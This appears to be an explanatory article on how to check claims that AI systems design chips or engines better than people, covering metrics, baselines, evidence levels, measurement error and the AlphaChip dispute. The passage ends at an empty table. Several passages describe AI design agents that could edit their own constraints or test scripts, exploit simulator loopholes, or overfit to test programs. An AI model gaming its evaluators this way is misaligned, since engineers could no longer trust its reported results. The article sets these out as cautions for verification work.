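# AI-generated engineering designs that outperform human designs: chips and engines as test cases

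## What counts as a design that beats all human designs

AI-generated engineering design is the use of artificial intelligence to work out the form of a physical product, such as the circuits of a processor or the cooling channels of a rocket engine. Software has done part of this work for decades. Programs that place components on a chip now routinely outperform people, as the chip design researcher Igor Markov points out in Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*, and wire routing, once considered a distinctly human skill, is undergraduate coursework. It is not yet clear whether an AI system can design a complete complex product, such as a processor or an engine, that performs better than every one people have designed.

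Two results announced on November 18, 2026 show why "beats all human designs" needs a definition. OpenAI reported that its models had improved circuits in Jalapeño, the company's first custom chip for running AI models. OpenAI estimated that the changes made the chip's vector unit, which does arithmetic on many numbers at once, about 13% smaller, according to 凤凰网's *AI开始优化芯片“大脑* (2026), a Chinese news report. Architect Labs' *Introducing Frostbite* (2026) describes a complete general-purpose processor that the startup's AI systems took from the instruction set to the final layout. The company puts the processor's performance per watt at 4.59 times that of a "modern, silicon-proven superscalar CPU".

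Neither the 13% figure nor Frostbite's 4.59 shows that an AI has beaten every human design. The 13% compares one block with the same block before the models changed it. The block is part of a chip that OpenAI developed with the chipmaker Broadcom, and OpenAI confirmed the improvements on physical chips. The 4.59 compares a whole processor with a core that Architect Labs doesn't name in its summary. Dosi (2026) notes in *Frostbite, la CPU progettata dall'AI promette 4,59x per watt* that this figure comes from a simulation of a 7-nanometer design, so the evidence for it is weaker than for the smaller 13% figure.

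### Five conditions

Markov warned that a model asked for the best chip for AI, without a formal statement of what "best" means, will produce something, but it could be anything. *Architectural Claims and Design Loops* (2026), a textbook chapter from Harvard's engineering school, gives such statements a general form. A claim about a design must specify the workload, the baseline, the range of permitted designs, the objectives, the constraints and the evidence. It must also specify what could overturn it, how large a commitment the evidence can support, and who makes the final decision. For the narrower claim that a design beats everything people have made, five conditions matter most: a fixed metric, the best existing design as the baseline, a complete and buildable design, a stated division of work between AI and people, and measurement on hardware.

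A metric is fixed only if the conditions of use are fixed too. Performance per watt can differ a good deal from one set of programs to another. Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, reports that Frostbite's lead shrinks to 3.83 times on the 15 test programs that its AI designers could not tune for. A metric may also need a minimum requirement alongside it. According to ServeTheHome, at Hot Chips 2026, a conference for chip designers, OpenAI presented efficiency as worthwhile only if a user's whole request finishes within its time limit. The textbook chapter's cautionary example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused a navigation component whose good record came only from Ariane 4 flights. On the new rocket's faster trajectory, a value grew too large for the software to convert, both channels shut down, and the rocket destroyed itself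 about forty seconds after launch.

The baseline is the existing design that engineers compare a new one with, and for a record it has to be the best one available under the same constraints. Downing describes Frostbite's rival as an in-order core, meaning one that runs instructions in program order. An in-order core can also be superscalar, meaning that it can start several instructions at once, so the two descriptions are compatible. The fastest commercial cores reorder instructions to avoid waiting, which uses more power. An in-order core may therefore be a fair baseline for efficiency, but beating one on speed would prove little. The two chips should also use the same manufacturing process, because a newer process provides smaller, more efficient transistors whoever designed the chip. A diesel engine can often gain efficiency by burning its fuel hotter, but this produces more nitrogen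 oxides in the exhaust, so an efficiency record that ignores emission limits is not a fair comparison with engines that had to meet them. Budgets matter too, since a designer with unlimited money can buy performance with exotic materials.

A design can improve on a strong baseline without beating every human design. In a podcast summarized in Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*, Greg Brockman of OpenAI described the Jalapeño work as taking "components that humans have already optimized" and applying computing power to them. An optimized component is a better baseline than a first draft, but it is still one company's version, and somebody else may have a smaller one.

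Completeness matters because improving one part of a design improves the whole by a smaller percentage. If a block fills 30% of a chip, making it 13% smaller saves about 4% of the chip. OpenAI reported that AI-written code for Jalapeño ran selected blocks of its GPT-OSS models 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts, but said this speedup applied to those blocks and not to the full model. If the blocks took up half of the running time, a speedup of 1.8 would make the full model about 1.29 times as fast. A part that looks excellent by itself can also cause problems elsewhere, for example by forcing changes in the compiler (the program that translates software into the processor's instructions) or by crowding the wiring. A complete design has had to resolve those conflicts. It also has to be buildable, so a rocket engine whose walls would melt does not count, however good its calculated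 thrust.

Whether a design counts as the AI's depends on how people and the AI divided the work. *Redwood* (2026), an earlier Architect Labs paper about a chip for running AI models, reports that two human architects wrote the specification and an AI system generated everything below it in under two weeks. The AI took on more of the design for Frostbite, but people still picked the 25 test programs and so decided what the chip should be good at, as TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) explains. The division is less clear in other projects. Sagar Karandikar, a Berkeley researcher whose team used an AI system to devise part of a processor's memory control, told Tom's Hardware that "there is still a lot of human guidance", with people supplying high-level ideas and the language model working out the finer policy. A person who narrows the search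 to a promising region may already have done the hardest part of the job.

Measurement on hardware comes last and is often the most expensive step. Simulators leave things out, and a search that tries thousands of designs is likely to find ones that score well because of those omissions. There are several grades of evidence between a formula and a running machine, but a world record requires measurements from the running machine, either a manufactured chip executing real programs or an engine burning real fuel on a test stand.

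### Why "best" may have no answer

Most machines have to be good at several things at once. *The Moonshot for Architecture 2.0*, from the same textbook, counts energy, reliability, cost and verification effort as parts of a computer's efficiency, alongside raw performance. Engineers compare such designs using Pareto dominance. Design X dominates design Y if X is at least as good as Y on every measure that matters and better on at least one. In symbols, if higher is better for every measure f, X dominates Y when fᵢ(X) ≥ fᵢ(Y) for every i and fⱼ(X) > fⱼ(Y) for at least one j.

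Take three invented chips, where more speed is better and less power is better:

| Chip | Speed (billion operations per second) | Power (watts) | Speed per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 60 | 5 | 12 |
| C | 50 | 6 | 8.3 |

B dominates C because it is faster and draws less power, so a buyer who cares only about these two measures has no reason to choose C. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A is faster and B draws less power. A and B form the Pareto frontier, the set of designs that no other design dominates.

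The choice between A and B depends on w, the amount of speed a buyer would give up to save one watt. Each chip's score is its speed minus w times its power. With w at 5, A scores 50 and B scores 35. With w at 10, A scores 0 and B scores 10. The two tie at w = 8. A is therefore the best chip for a buyer with cheap electricity and B is the best for a buyer with a small battery, so "the best chip" is only defined for a particular buyer.

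Suppose an AI system designs a fourth chip with a speed of 70 at 7 watts. No chip in the table dominates it, because A draws more power and B and C are slower. But it doesn't dominate any of them either, and on speed per watt it only ties with A and loses to B. "No human design dominates ours" is therefore a weak claim. To dominate all three chips, the new chip would need a speed of at least 100 at no more than 5 watts, which is at least 20 operations per watt on the table's scale, compared with B's 12. A design that is claimed to beat every human design must either dominate all of them or have the top score on a metric that someone fixed in advance. Dominance gets harder with each added measure, so most real claims rely on a top score.

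### From specification to tape-out

A chip starts as a specification of which software it must run, how fast, and on how many watts. The architecture is the processor's interface to software, mainly its instruction set, which is the list of operations a program can use. The microarchitecture is how the circuits are organized to carry out those operations. If the instruction set includes multiplication, for example, the microarchitecture determines how many multipliers the chip has, how many clock cycles each multiplication takes, and where numbers are held before they are multiplied.

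Engineers then write the design as register-transfer level code, or RTL, which describes what a digital circuit does in each clock cycle. RTL looks like a computer program, but the hardware it describes all operates at the same time. In synthesis, a design tool translates the RTL into a network of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each perform a simple logical operation or store a bit. Layout then positions the cells, distributes the clock signal and draws the wires. The result is a file of geometric shapes, usually in GDSII format, and sending it to be manufactured is called tape-out. Verification, which checks that the circuit still meets its specification, continues throughout these steps.

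An AI system can work at any of these stages, and short descriptions of results often omit which one. OpenAI's models rewrote circuits inside existing blocks. The journalist Luke James reports that Design Conductor, from the company Verkor, goes from a written specification to a GDSII file without human help. Nvidia's NVCell draws the standard cells themselves. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* reports that work that took eight engineers about ten months now runs overnight on a single graphics processor, and that the resulting cells match or beat the human versions in area, power and signal speed. This is close to dominance in the strict sense, though each cell has only a few transistors.

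Engineers usually judge circuits of any size by those three measures (power, performance and area, or PPA). Power covers the energy circuits use when they switch and the current that leaks through them when idle. Performance depends on the clock rate and how much work the circuit completes in each cycle. Area largely determines cost, because factories process silicon in wafers of fixed size and can fit more small chips on each wafer.

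Speed, power and area trade off against each other, so a gain in only one is hard to interpret. Switching power grows roughly with the clock rate times the square of the voltage. Cutting both by 20% leaves the chip running at 80% of its speed on about 51% of its switching power (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512). Performance per watt rises by a factor of nearly 1.6 with no change to the design, although leakage makes the real gain smaller. A fair comparison of efficiency therefore holds speed constant or reports it alongside performance per watt. Similarly, a block that is 13% smaller is a clear improvement only if it still meets its clock rate and draws no more power than before.

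### Two measures for engines

For engines that turn a shaft, the central figure is brake thermal efficiency, the share of the fuel's energy that reaches the output shaft. The name comes from the brake that testers use to load the engine. It equals shaft power divided by fuel flow times heating value:

η = P / (ṁ × H)

Here P is the shaft power, ṁ the mass of fuel that the engine burns per second, and H the heat that each kilogram of fuel releases. A diesel engine that burns 5 grams of fuel per second, at 43 megajoules per kilogram, takes in 215 kilowatts. If it delivers 100 kilowatts at the shaft, its efficiency is 46.5%.

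Efficiencies calculated with this formula may not be comparable. A fuel's higher heating value includes the heat that water vapor in the exhaust would release by condensing, while its lower heating value excludes it. For diesel fuel the higher value is 6 or 7% larger, and using it reduces the same engine's efficiency to about 44%. Efficiency also varies with speed and load, and a headline figure normally describes the engine's best operating point, which a truck in traffic seldom reaches.

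Rocket engines have no shaft, so engineers rate them by specific impulse, the thrust an engine gets from each unit of propellant weight used per second:

Isp = F / (ṁ × g₀)

F is the thrust, ṁ is the mass of propellant the engine uses per second, and g₀ is standard gravity, 9.81 meters per second squared. An engine that produces 20 kilonewtons from 7 kilograms of propellant per second has a specific impulse of about 291 seconds. A rocket with a higher specific impulse needs less propellant for the same change of speed.

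The choice of propellants largely determines this number before anyone designs the engine. The best hydrogen engines exceed 450 seconds in a vacuum, while kerosene engines reach about 360, because hydrogen's exhaust is lighter and leaves faster. The same engine also scores lower at sea level than in space because the surrounding air pushes against the exhaust. Anyone claiming a rocket record therefore has to state the propellants and the outside pressure. They also have to address the engine's weight and cost, or the comparison will have the same problem as the one between the three chips.

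### Propose, evaluate, select, repeat

Nearly all AI design systems for chips and engines work in a cycle. The system proposes a candidate, an evaluator scores it, a rule determines which candidates to keep, and the outcome shapes the next proposals. The evaluator can be a formula, a simulator, a design tool or a physical test, and its speed limits how many candidates the system can try. A formula can score millions in a short time, a detailed simulation may need hours for each one, and a test stand may get through a few a week. *Architectural Claims and Design Loops* adds to this cycle a record of the evidence from each round and an explicit decision to accept, reject, revise or escalate. Without these, outsiders can't see how the search arrived at the winning design.

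Evolutionary search keeps a population of designs and improves it over many generations. Suppose twelve numbers describe the shape of a piston's crown, and the program starts with 200 random shapes. A simulator scores them all, and the program keeps the best 40 and replaces the other 160 with offspring that combine numbers from two parents and add small random changes. After many generations, the population clusters around good shapes. The method works well on rough, irregular problems, and nobody has to understand why a shape works. But it requires a great many evaluations, and the result can depend heavily on the starting designs.

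In reinforcement learning, a program tries sequences of moves, such as placing a block on a chip or changing a connection in a circuit, and receives a score for the outcome. It then adjusts itself so that moves that led to high scores become more likely. What it learns on one chip can carry over to another, which plain evolutionary search does not offer. Nvidia's PrefixRL designs arithmetic circuits this way, with a reward for meeting the timing limit using as little area and power as possible. Its 64-bit adder, a circuit that sums two numbers, takes up 25% less area than the version from industry-standard design tools, according to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*. Nvidia's Bill Dally has described PrefixRL's "bizarre" circuits as 20 to 30% better than human designs. The two figures have different baselines, and the design tools' adder may not be the best one anyone has designed.

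Surrogate-guided optimization is used when the evaluator is slow. Engineers run the slow simulation on perhaps a few hundred designs and train a surrogate model, a fast approximation of the simulation, on the results. The surrogate then screens many thousands of candidates, the simulator checks the most promising ones, and the new results are added to the training data. In the version called Bayesian optimization, the model also estimates its uncertainty, and the search runs some simulations where that uncertainty is highest. *MetRex* (Abdelatty, Ma and Reda, 2025) used a language model to predict a circuit's area, delay and static power directly from its code, without running synthesis. The model came within 5% of the true value for 17.4% more designs than the best regression models did, though it remained weak on complex circuits. Predictions with a 5% error are good enough to discard bad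 candidates but can't prove a 3% gain. The search also makes such errors worse, because the candidate with the highest predicted score is often one that the surrogate overrates.

Language-model agents are the newest of these methods. The model writes or edits the design as code, runs the design tools, reads their reports and tries again. It can draw on published research and change the structure of a design, whereas older optimizers mostly adjust numbers that a person has laid out for them. *AI Designed a CPU From Scratch* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Frostbite's agents considered 58 design ideas and kept 37. Many systems mix the methods. *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Karandikar's team built on Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, where a language model supplies the variations for an evolutionary search. An agent with access to the whole project can also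 edit the constraints and test scripts that produce its score. If it relaxes a timing limit, the final report looks the same as if the chip had become faster.

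## How a claimed performance record is checked

An engineer can catch a relaxed timing limit by rerunning the timing tool with the original constraints, somewhere the agent can't access. Checking a whole record means testing separately whether the design works correctly and whether it performs as well as its makers report. A processor that gets one multiplication in a billion wrong can still be very fast. Some faults even raise the score, because a machine that skips part of its work finishes sooner.

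How much evidence a design needs depends on what its makers plan to do with it. *What the Architect Owns* (2026), another chapter of the Harvard textbook Architecture 2.0, describes a "commitment ladder" that runs from a design report through RTL and a verified implementation to a design ready for tape-out. The standard of evidence rises with the consequences of an error. Unlike a software bug, which a company can patch overnight, a bug in silicon can force a respin, a new manufacturing run that costs millions of dollars and causes months of delay.

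### Six levels of evidence for chips

The easiest evidence to get comes from simulation. A microarchitectural simulator imitates a processor's main parts, such as its caches and queues, but not the circuits themselves, and counts the clock cycles that a test program would need. Such simulators can't give reliable figures for power, area or the slowest signal path, as Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026) note in *CHIA*, a paper on a Berkeley framework for running AI agents alongside chip design tools. Gupta and colleagues therefore had to check by hand that real hardware could implement ArchAgent's winning designs.

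The cycle counts can also be wrong. Cui and colleagues had Claude rewrite a processor model in gem5, a widely used simulator, to match the behavior of the RTL of an open-source core called BOOM. After 202 rounds over about ten and a half days, the model's cycle counts were within 3% of the RTL's on the 36 small programs that guided the rewriting. On programs Claude had never seen, the average error was just under 7%. Two similar designs would share much of that error, so a simulator can still rank them, but a 3% win over a very different design could be simulator error.

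An RTL simulator executes the design's code. Its cycle counts are exact for the circuits the code describes, but simulating a few seconds of a chip's operation can take hours.

Formal equivalence checking can prove that a rewritten circuit behaves like the original. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, too many to simulate. An equivalence checker turns both circuits into logical formulas and searches for an input that makes their outputs differ. If it proves that no such input exists, engineers can swap in the new version without changing what the chip computes. The proof doesn't cover speed or power, and it won't reveal a bug that both versions share. It is also much harder when the rewrite moves work from one clock cycle to another, and a wholly new processor has no original to compare it with.

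For new features, engineers usually resort to testing. When Cui and colleagues had agents add groups of instructions to BOOM, the framework ran random mixes of instructions on both the new RTL and a trusted software model of the instruction set, then compared the results. These tests cover only the cases that happen to come up in the random mixes. The language model cost $5 to $46 per group. Comparing the results took 50 to 66% of the machine time, and generating the tests took most of the rest.

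After layout, a timing tool adds up the delays of the cells and wires along each path and checks that the slowest signal arrives before the clock edge that needs it. The spare time is called slack, and if it is negative, the chip has to run at a lower clock rate. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports that the layout of VerCore, a processor that Verkor's agent designed in 12 hours, meets timing at 1.48 GHz. That clock rate was calculated from the layout, not measured on a chip. Power analysis tools similarly calculate power use from how often each wire switches, so the result depends on which program the engineers assume the chip is running.

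Both calculations depend on the factory's description of its transistors and wires, and a gain in one manufacturing process may disappear in another. In another of the Berkeley experiments, an agent rearranged BOOM's circuits to shorten the slowest paths, using an open 130-nanometer process. The estimated clock rate rose from about 47 to 95 MHz, and the model use cost $202. The team also synthesized every version for a commercial 16-nanometer process, without showing the agent the results. In that process, the first change improved the slowest path by about 70%, and none of the later changes helped. These estimates came from synthesis, before layout, and were noisy. Two versions came out much slower, which the team traced to the synthesis tool rather than the agent's changes.

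An FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire after manufacture, runs the design itself at millions of cycles per second, fast enough to start Linux and finish long programs. Cui and colleagues ran the whole SPEC CPU2006 integer suite, a standard set of test programs totaling more than 25 trillion instructions, on their modified cores. ChampSim, the simulator ArchAgent uses, can take over 12 hours to simulate one billion instructions. At that rate, a single simulation of the suite would take more than 30 years.

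An FPGA's clock rate and power draw are weak evidence of the final chip's, and the main memory is often still a model. *Bridging Simulation and Silicon* (Barai, Kamalakkannan and colleagues, 2025) compared FPGA simulations of two commercial processors with the processors themselves. For the desktop chip SG2042, speeds nearly matched on a test of pure calculation, but on tests of main memory the simulation reached only 28 to 43% of the real chip's speed. A molecular dynamics run took 4 seconds on the chip and 21 seconds of simulated time in the simulation. The simulator modeled an older, slower type of memory, and the manufacturer doesn't publish the core's internal details. A company simulating its own design would probably get closer.

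Tests on a finished chip measure clock rate and power together, at real temperatures and voltages. But chips from the same factory vary, so an unusually good sample can make a design look better than it is, and a power figure may leave out memory or cooling. Measuring the whole chip also can't show which part of the design produced the gain. OpenAI measured 1.5 to 1.9 times more AI work per watt on Jalapeño than on the comparison systems, with three openly available models. That gain reflects everything people decided about the chip, and the circuits the AI rewrote may account for very little of it.

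In an independent benchmark, someone other than the maker chooses the test. The research firm SemiAnalysis ran its own benchmark, InferenceX, on Jalapeño, with OpenAI engineers in the lab. Testing a new chip often requires the maker's help, but then experts have tuned one side of the comparison. Independent researchers also need enough code and data to rerun the baseline, and much of the dispute over Google's chip-layout system AlphaChip is about whether they have it.

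### From combustion models to certified engines

Engine designers start with simulation as well. A flow simulation divides the gas in a cylinder or combustion chamber into perhaps millions of small cells and calculates how mass, momentum and heat move between them. The smallest eddies are smaller than the cells, and burning fuel involves hundreds of chemical reactions, so the software approximates both. It may predict the average pressure correctly but miss knock, soot or a hot spot on a wall. Rocket designers have often been surprised by combustion instability, in which pressure waves build up in the chamber and can destroy it in a fraction of a second. Engineers on the Apollo program's F-1 engine tested for it by setting off small bombs inside the running engine.

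A component rig tests one part, such as an injector, a compressor stage or a single cylinder, with real gas. This can reveal errors in the simulation of that part, but the test conditions are idealized. A compressor receives smooth air on a rig, for example, but may receive swirling air in an aircraft. Single-cylinder rigs often use outside pumps to supply compressed air and oil pressure, so their efficiency figures can omit losses that a complete engine would have. A figure that omits these losses isn't a brake thermal efficiency and can't support a record for one.

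Engineers run the whole engine on an instrumented test stand and measure fuel flow along with torque or thrust. This is the lowest level of testing that can support a performance record. A short run can't show whether the engine will last. A rocket chamber that survives ten seconds may crack after twenty firings, and a piston engine may be efficient because it runs at temperatures that slowly burn its valves.

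Engineers use endurance runs to find that kind of damage. American rules for aircraft engines, for example, require a 150-hour test on a fixed schedule, much of it at high power, after which engineers take the engine apart and inspect it. Certification also covers requirements that efficiency tests don't. A jet engine has to contain a broken fan blade and cope with birds being sucked in, and a truck engine has to stay within emission limits over a set cycle of speeds and loads. Rocket engines have no equivalent certificate, so the launch company or its customer sets the qualification tests. Passing any of these tests shows that a design is fit for use, but not that it is the best, because the requirements are minimums.

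### How small a gain an engine test can show

Testers calculate brake thermal efficiency from four measurements: torque and rotation speed, which together give the shaft power, and the flow and heating value of the fuel. An error in any of these measurements carries over into the result. If the errors are independent, their percentages combine as the root of the sum of squares:

u(η) = √(u(torque)² + u(speed)² + u(fuel flow)² + u(heating value)²)

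If the standard uncertainties are 0.5% for torque, 0.05% for speed, 0.5% for fuel flow and 0.3% for heating value, the combined uncertainty in efficiency is 0.77%. For the diesel engine with an efficiency of 46.5%, that is about 0.36 percentage points. The usual 95% range extends twice that far on each side, from 45.8 to 47.2%.

If two laboratories tested the old and new engines, the uncertainties of both measurements count. The uncertainty of the difference is √2 times 0.77%, or 1.09%. Doubling it gives 2.2%, and 2.2% of 46.5% is about one percentage point. A new engine at 47% would therefore not have a clear lead over an old one at 46.5%, and would need to reach about 47.5%.

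Testing both engines on the same stand with the same fuel makes the comparison much more reliable. A torque sensor that reads 0.4% high then inflates both results equally, leaving only the scatter between runs to obscure the difference. If that scatter is 0.2%, a gain of roughly 0.3 points is enough to detect. Averaging repeated runs reduces the scatter further but doesn't correct the sensor's constant error.

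The same arithmetic applies to specific impulse. If thrust and propellant flow are each uncertain by 0.5%, the engine's rating of 291 seconds is uncertain by plus or minus 4 seconds. Both quantities are hard to measure on a rocket stand. The propellant pipes act as stiff springs, so part of the thrust bypasses the sensor. Many flow meters measure volume, and the density of a very cold propellant such as liquid oxygen changes with its temperature. Confirming a claimed gain of two seconds therefore requires either better instruments or a careful back-to-back comparison.

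### Why the winner looks better than it is

Those calculations assume someone picked the two designs before measuring them. An optimizer picks a design because it scored well, which increases the error in the winning design's score.

Imagine 1,000 designs that are all equally good, and an evaluator whose scores have a random error of 1%, spread in the usual bell curve. Any one design has about a 1 in 740 chance of scoring more than 3% too high. With 1,000 designs, at least one probably will, and the search will choose the luckiest. The winner's average error is

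σ × ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

where n is the number of candidates, σ is the size of the error, φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(x) is the share of that curve below x. For 1,000 candidates the integral equals 3.24, so the winner looks about 3.2% better than it is.

| Equally good candidates | Average overstatement of the winner, with 1% error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 10 | 1.5% |
| 100 | 2.5% |
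| 1,000 | 3.2% |
| 10,000 | 3.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9% |

The overstatement grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from a thousand to a million adds less than two percentage points. Candidates also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. If true quality varies by 1% and the error is also 1%, the best of 1,000 will look about 4.6% better than the average design, and half of that lead will be real. Designs that descend from the same parent tend to share errors, which reduces the overstatement further.

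Selecting the best of several results with 1% errors could not produce Jalapeño's 13% area saving, but it matters in fields where gains are small. Gupta and colleagues report that new winning cache replacement policies, the rules for what a processor's fast memory discards when it is full, typically beat old ones by 1 to 3%.

Measuring the winner again removes the bias if the second measurement's error is independent of the first and the team reports only the second number. If the team remeasures the top 20 and reports the best of those, the bias returns at up to 1.9%. A simulator's errors also vary from one design to the next, much as random errors do, but it usually gives the same answer each time it runs the same design. Running the winner again would then reproduce the same wrong score, so the check needs a different evaluator.

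### Loopholes and familiar tests

Some errors are flaws that a search can exploit. Early in the ArchAgent project, a cache policy called Policy12 appeared to beat the best human-designed policy by 3% in one setting and 4% in another. It did this by not storing some writes in the cache. A real processor would have to send those writes on to main memory. ChampSim doesn't support that operation, so the writes disappeared, which left more room in the cache and reduced traffic to memory. A line of code in ChampSim was supposed to stop the program if this happened, but the compiler removes such checks when it optimizes for speed, which the team needed.

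A working computer that lost its writes would soon produce wrong answers. ChampSim replays a recorded list of instructions without computing their results, so it couldn't reveal the problem that way. Gupta and colleagues call the episode a "simulator escape" and recommend simulators closer to the actual hardware.

Tuning to the test programs is harder to spot, because the design does run those programs faster. In the Berkeley attempt to match gem5 to BOOM, one late version added a setting that switched off a penalty after a certain number of uses. The agent wrote that it had calibrated the threshold to one training program's inner loop. In the same version, accuracy fell sharply on a sorting program the agent couldn't see.

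The usual remedy is to test the design on held-out workloads. Frostbite, for example, had a smaller lead on the programs its agents could not tune for. This test works only if the held-out workloads are not used in the search. A team that produces ten versions and publishes the one with the best held-out score has used the held-out programs to select the design, as if they were training programs.

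A second evaluator helps if its flaws differ from those of the evaluator that guided the search. An agent's own assessment of its design is a poor substitute. *ArchEval v0.5* (2026), a test of AI agents as computer architects, found them weak at judging the designs they submitted and at predicting performance. Most of the agents read the simulator's code but did not use it for experiments, though OpenAI's Codex built small experiments of its own.

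The agent should also have no way to alter the evaluator. When Cui and colleagues had agents add instructions to BOOM, they kept the agents in separate software containers and gave them only the traces needed for debugging, with no other information about the verification tools. The researchers built this isolation for models that make mistakes, and say it doesn't account for a malicious one.

### The University of Tokyo's FPGA study

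Repeated runs on hardware exposed a bad candidate design in a University of Tokyo project from October 2026. *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (Itoh and Kadomoto, 2026) describes how AI agents turned a very simple processor into a fast one, using the open instruction set RISC-V. A person set the goals, suggested directions such as out-of-order execution, approved the work and decided when to stop. The agents did the detailed design, wrote the register-transfer-level (RTL) code and tested it. In part of the project, a GPT model or Claude Opus 5.5 coordinated the work, and a Qwen model did the implementation and analysis.

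The main test was CoreMark, a small benchmark that repeats the same tasks and must run for at least ten seconds. The team used 8,000 iterations, which took the final processor 10.95 seconds. Simulating that run at RTL level took 3.91 hours. Building and running the FPGA version took 24.5 minutes, which was 9.6 times faster, and once built, it could be loaded and run in less than half a minute. On 18 programs from Embench, another benchmark suite, the FPGA route was 13.7 times faster than simulation. The agents still simulated most candidates and ran only a few on the board. For three changes that the team adopted, the records list 29 candidates, of which 27 went through simulation, 6 reached the FPGA build and 2 ran on the board.

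One candidate added a new branch predictor, which guesses the path a program will take so that the processor can work ahead. It used fewer cycles than the previous version in a 10-iteration diagnostic, but 9.98% more over 8,000 iterations. The implementation agent ran it twice on the board and kept the older version. A full RTL simulation produced the same cycle count more than three hours later.

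The coordinating agent then assigned another agent to find the cause. Measuring each iteration separately showed that the new core used 2.62% fewer cycles from iterations 2 to 237. It slowed abruptly at iteration 238 and stayed slow, using 10.29% more cycles from iterations 239 to 2,000.

The fault was in the part of the core that handles memory reads, not in the new branch predictor. An out-of-order processor may read from memory before earlier writes have finished. If one of those writes was to the same address, the processor has the wrong value and must repeat the read. The Tokyo core has a load-wait predictor to prevent such repeats. After one repeat, the predictor stored a setting that made the read wait for older writes to complete. The predictor revised its settings only after a repeat, and the waiting prevented any more repeats, so it never revised this one. The read therefore waited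 every time it ran and tied up a slot that other memory operations needed.

The agents confirmed this by changing one thing at a time. When they cleared the predictor's entry instead of storing the long wait, the abrupt slowdown disappeared from a 400-iteration simulation. They also ran the new core's software on the old core for 300 iterations and saw no slowdown, so the software wasn't responsible. The coordinator asked for a fix that couldn't get stuck and chose one that needed no extra storage.

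The simulator was accurate here, and the error came from stopping it too early. At the speed of the full simulation, 300 iterations would have taken about nine minutes and exposed the fault, but nobody knew in advance that 300 would be enough. The FPGA made it practical to run all 8,000.

Over the whole project, the processor's score rose from 1.36 to 5.61 CoreMark iterations per second per megahertz, and its clock rate on the FPGA rose from 25 to 130 MHz. Together, these gains made it about 21 times as fast. The final core can start three instructions per cycle, and it met its timing limit with 0.003 nanoseconds to spare.

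Itoh and Kadomoto compare the new core with published figures for two open-source processors designed for FPGAs. Per megahertz, the new core beats the stronger one, NaxRiscv, by 12%. But NaxRiscv runs at 155 MHz, which works out to about 778 iterations per second, compared with the new core's 731. NaxRiscv also uses fewer than half as many FPGA logic elements. Its figures come from a faster grade of FPGA, with different memory and compiler settings, so the comparison doesn't establish which core would be faster on the same chip.

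## Google's AlphaChip and the dispute over its baselines

Unequal test conditions left the Tokyo comparison undecided, and they are also central to a five-year dispute over AlphaChip, Google's AI system for arranging the parts of a chip. Google calls AlphaChip's layouts superhuman and has used them in several generations of its own AI chips. Critics argue that Google compared AlphaChip with weak versions of older methods, and that ordinary software does the same job better with a fraction of the computing power.

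### Floorplanning and wirelength

AlphaChip works on floorplanning, an early part of layout. Engineers divide a large chip into dozens of blocks. A block may contain a few hundred macros, which are large components such as memory arrays, and millions of much smaller standard cells. Floorplanning fixes the positions of the macros, and other software then fits the standard cells around them. Long wires use more power and delay signals, so connected parts should be close together. But if too many wires cross the same region, the routing software runs out of room, a problem called congestion. A signal that has to detour around a large memory may also arrive too late for its clock edge.

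Commercial tools can take up to 72 hours to evaluate one floorplan, as Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues reported in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), the *Nature* paper that made AlphaChip famous. Placement programs therefore rely on a quick estimate of wirelength. A net is a set of pins that the wiring has to join, and its half-perimeter wirelength (HPWL) is half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle that contains them all:

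HPWL = (max x − min x) + (max y − min y)

For example, a net with pins at (10, 20), (40, 60), (70, 30) and (50, 90), measured in micrometers, has x values from 10 to 70 and y values from 20 to 90, so its estimated wire length is 60 + 70 = 130 micrometers. Chip wires run horizontally and vertically, and the shortest wiring that joins these pins is 140 micrometers long. The estimate matches the shortest wiring for nets with two or three pins but can be too low for nets with more, so AlphaChip multiplies it by a factor that grows with the number of pins.

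Adding up the lengths of the nets gives a total for the block. Every micrometer counts equally in this total, although extra length does far more harm on the slowest signal path than on a path with time to spare.

### How AlphaChip lays out a block

AlphaChip first simplifies the circuit. It groups the millions of standard cells into a few thousand clusters and divides the block into a grid of about 30 rows and 30 columns on average.

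A graph neural network then converts the circuit into lists of numbers. Each macro or cluster is a node in the graph, and each connection is an edge. A node starts with a list that describes its type, size, position and connections. In each round, the network computes a new list for every edge from the two nodes it joins, then updates every node's list from the average of its edges' lists. After several rounds, a node's list also reflects the parts of the circuit around it. Google trained this network to predict the scores of 10,000 existing layouts, then built it into the program that places macros.

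That program places one macro at a time, starting with the largest. For each macro, it assigns a probability to every grid cell, rules out cells where the macro would overlap another or make the area too dense, and draws a position from the rest. Once all the macros are placed, a simpler method places the clusters by treating connections as springs that pull the connected parts together.

Only then does the system receive a reward:

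R = −(wirelength + 0.01 × congestion + 0.01 × density)

Wirelength is the estimate described above, congestion is the average crowding in the busiest tenth of the grid, and density measures how tightly the components are packed. The expression in parentheses is a proxy cost, a fast substitute for the timing, power and area figures a commercial tool would produce. Every move before the last earns zero, so the system has to work out from one number which of perhaps hundreds of moves were good. This takes tens of thousands of trial layouts. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement* (2026) lists this inefficiency among AlphaChip's main weaknesses.

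Pre-training is meant to reduce the time AlphaChip needs to train on each new block. Google trained AlphaChip on 20 blocks for 48 hours, then tuned it on each new block for up to six hours. In Google's tests, a pre-trained system tuned for 12 hours beat one trained from scratch for 24 hours.

### What Google reported

The 2021 paper compares AlphaChip's floorplans for five blocks of a TPU, Google's AI chip, with the production layouts that the company's engineers had refined over several months. The table gives AlphaChip's results relative to those of the engineers' layouts, so negative numbers mean AlphaChip did better.

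| Block | Area | Power | Wirelength |
|---|---|---|---|
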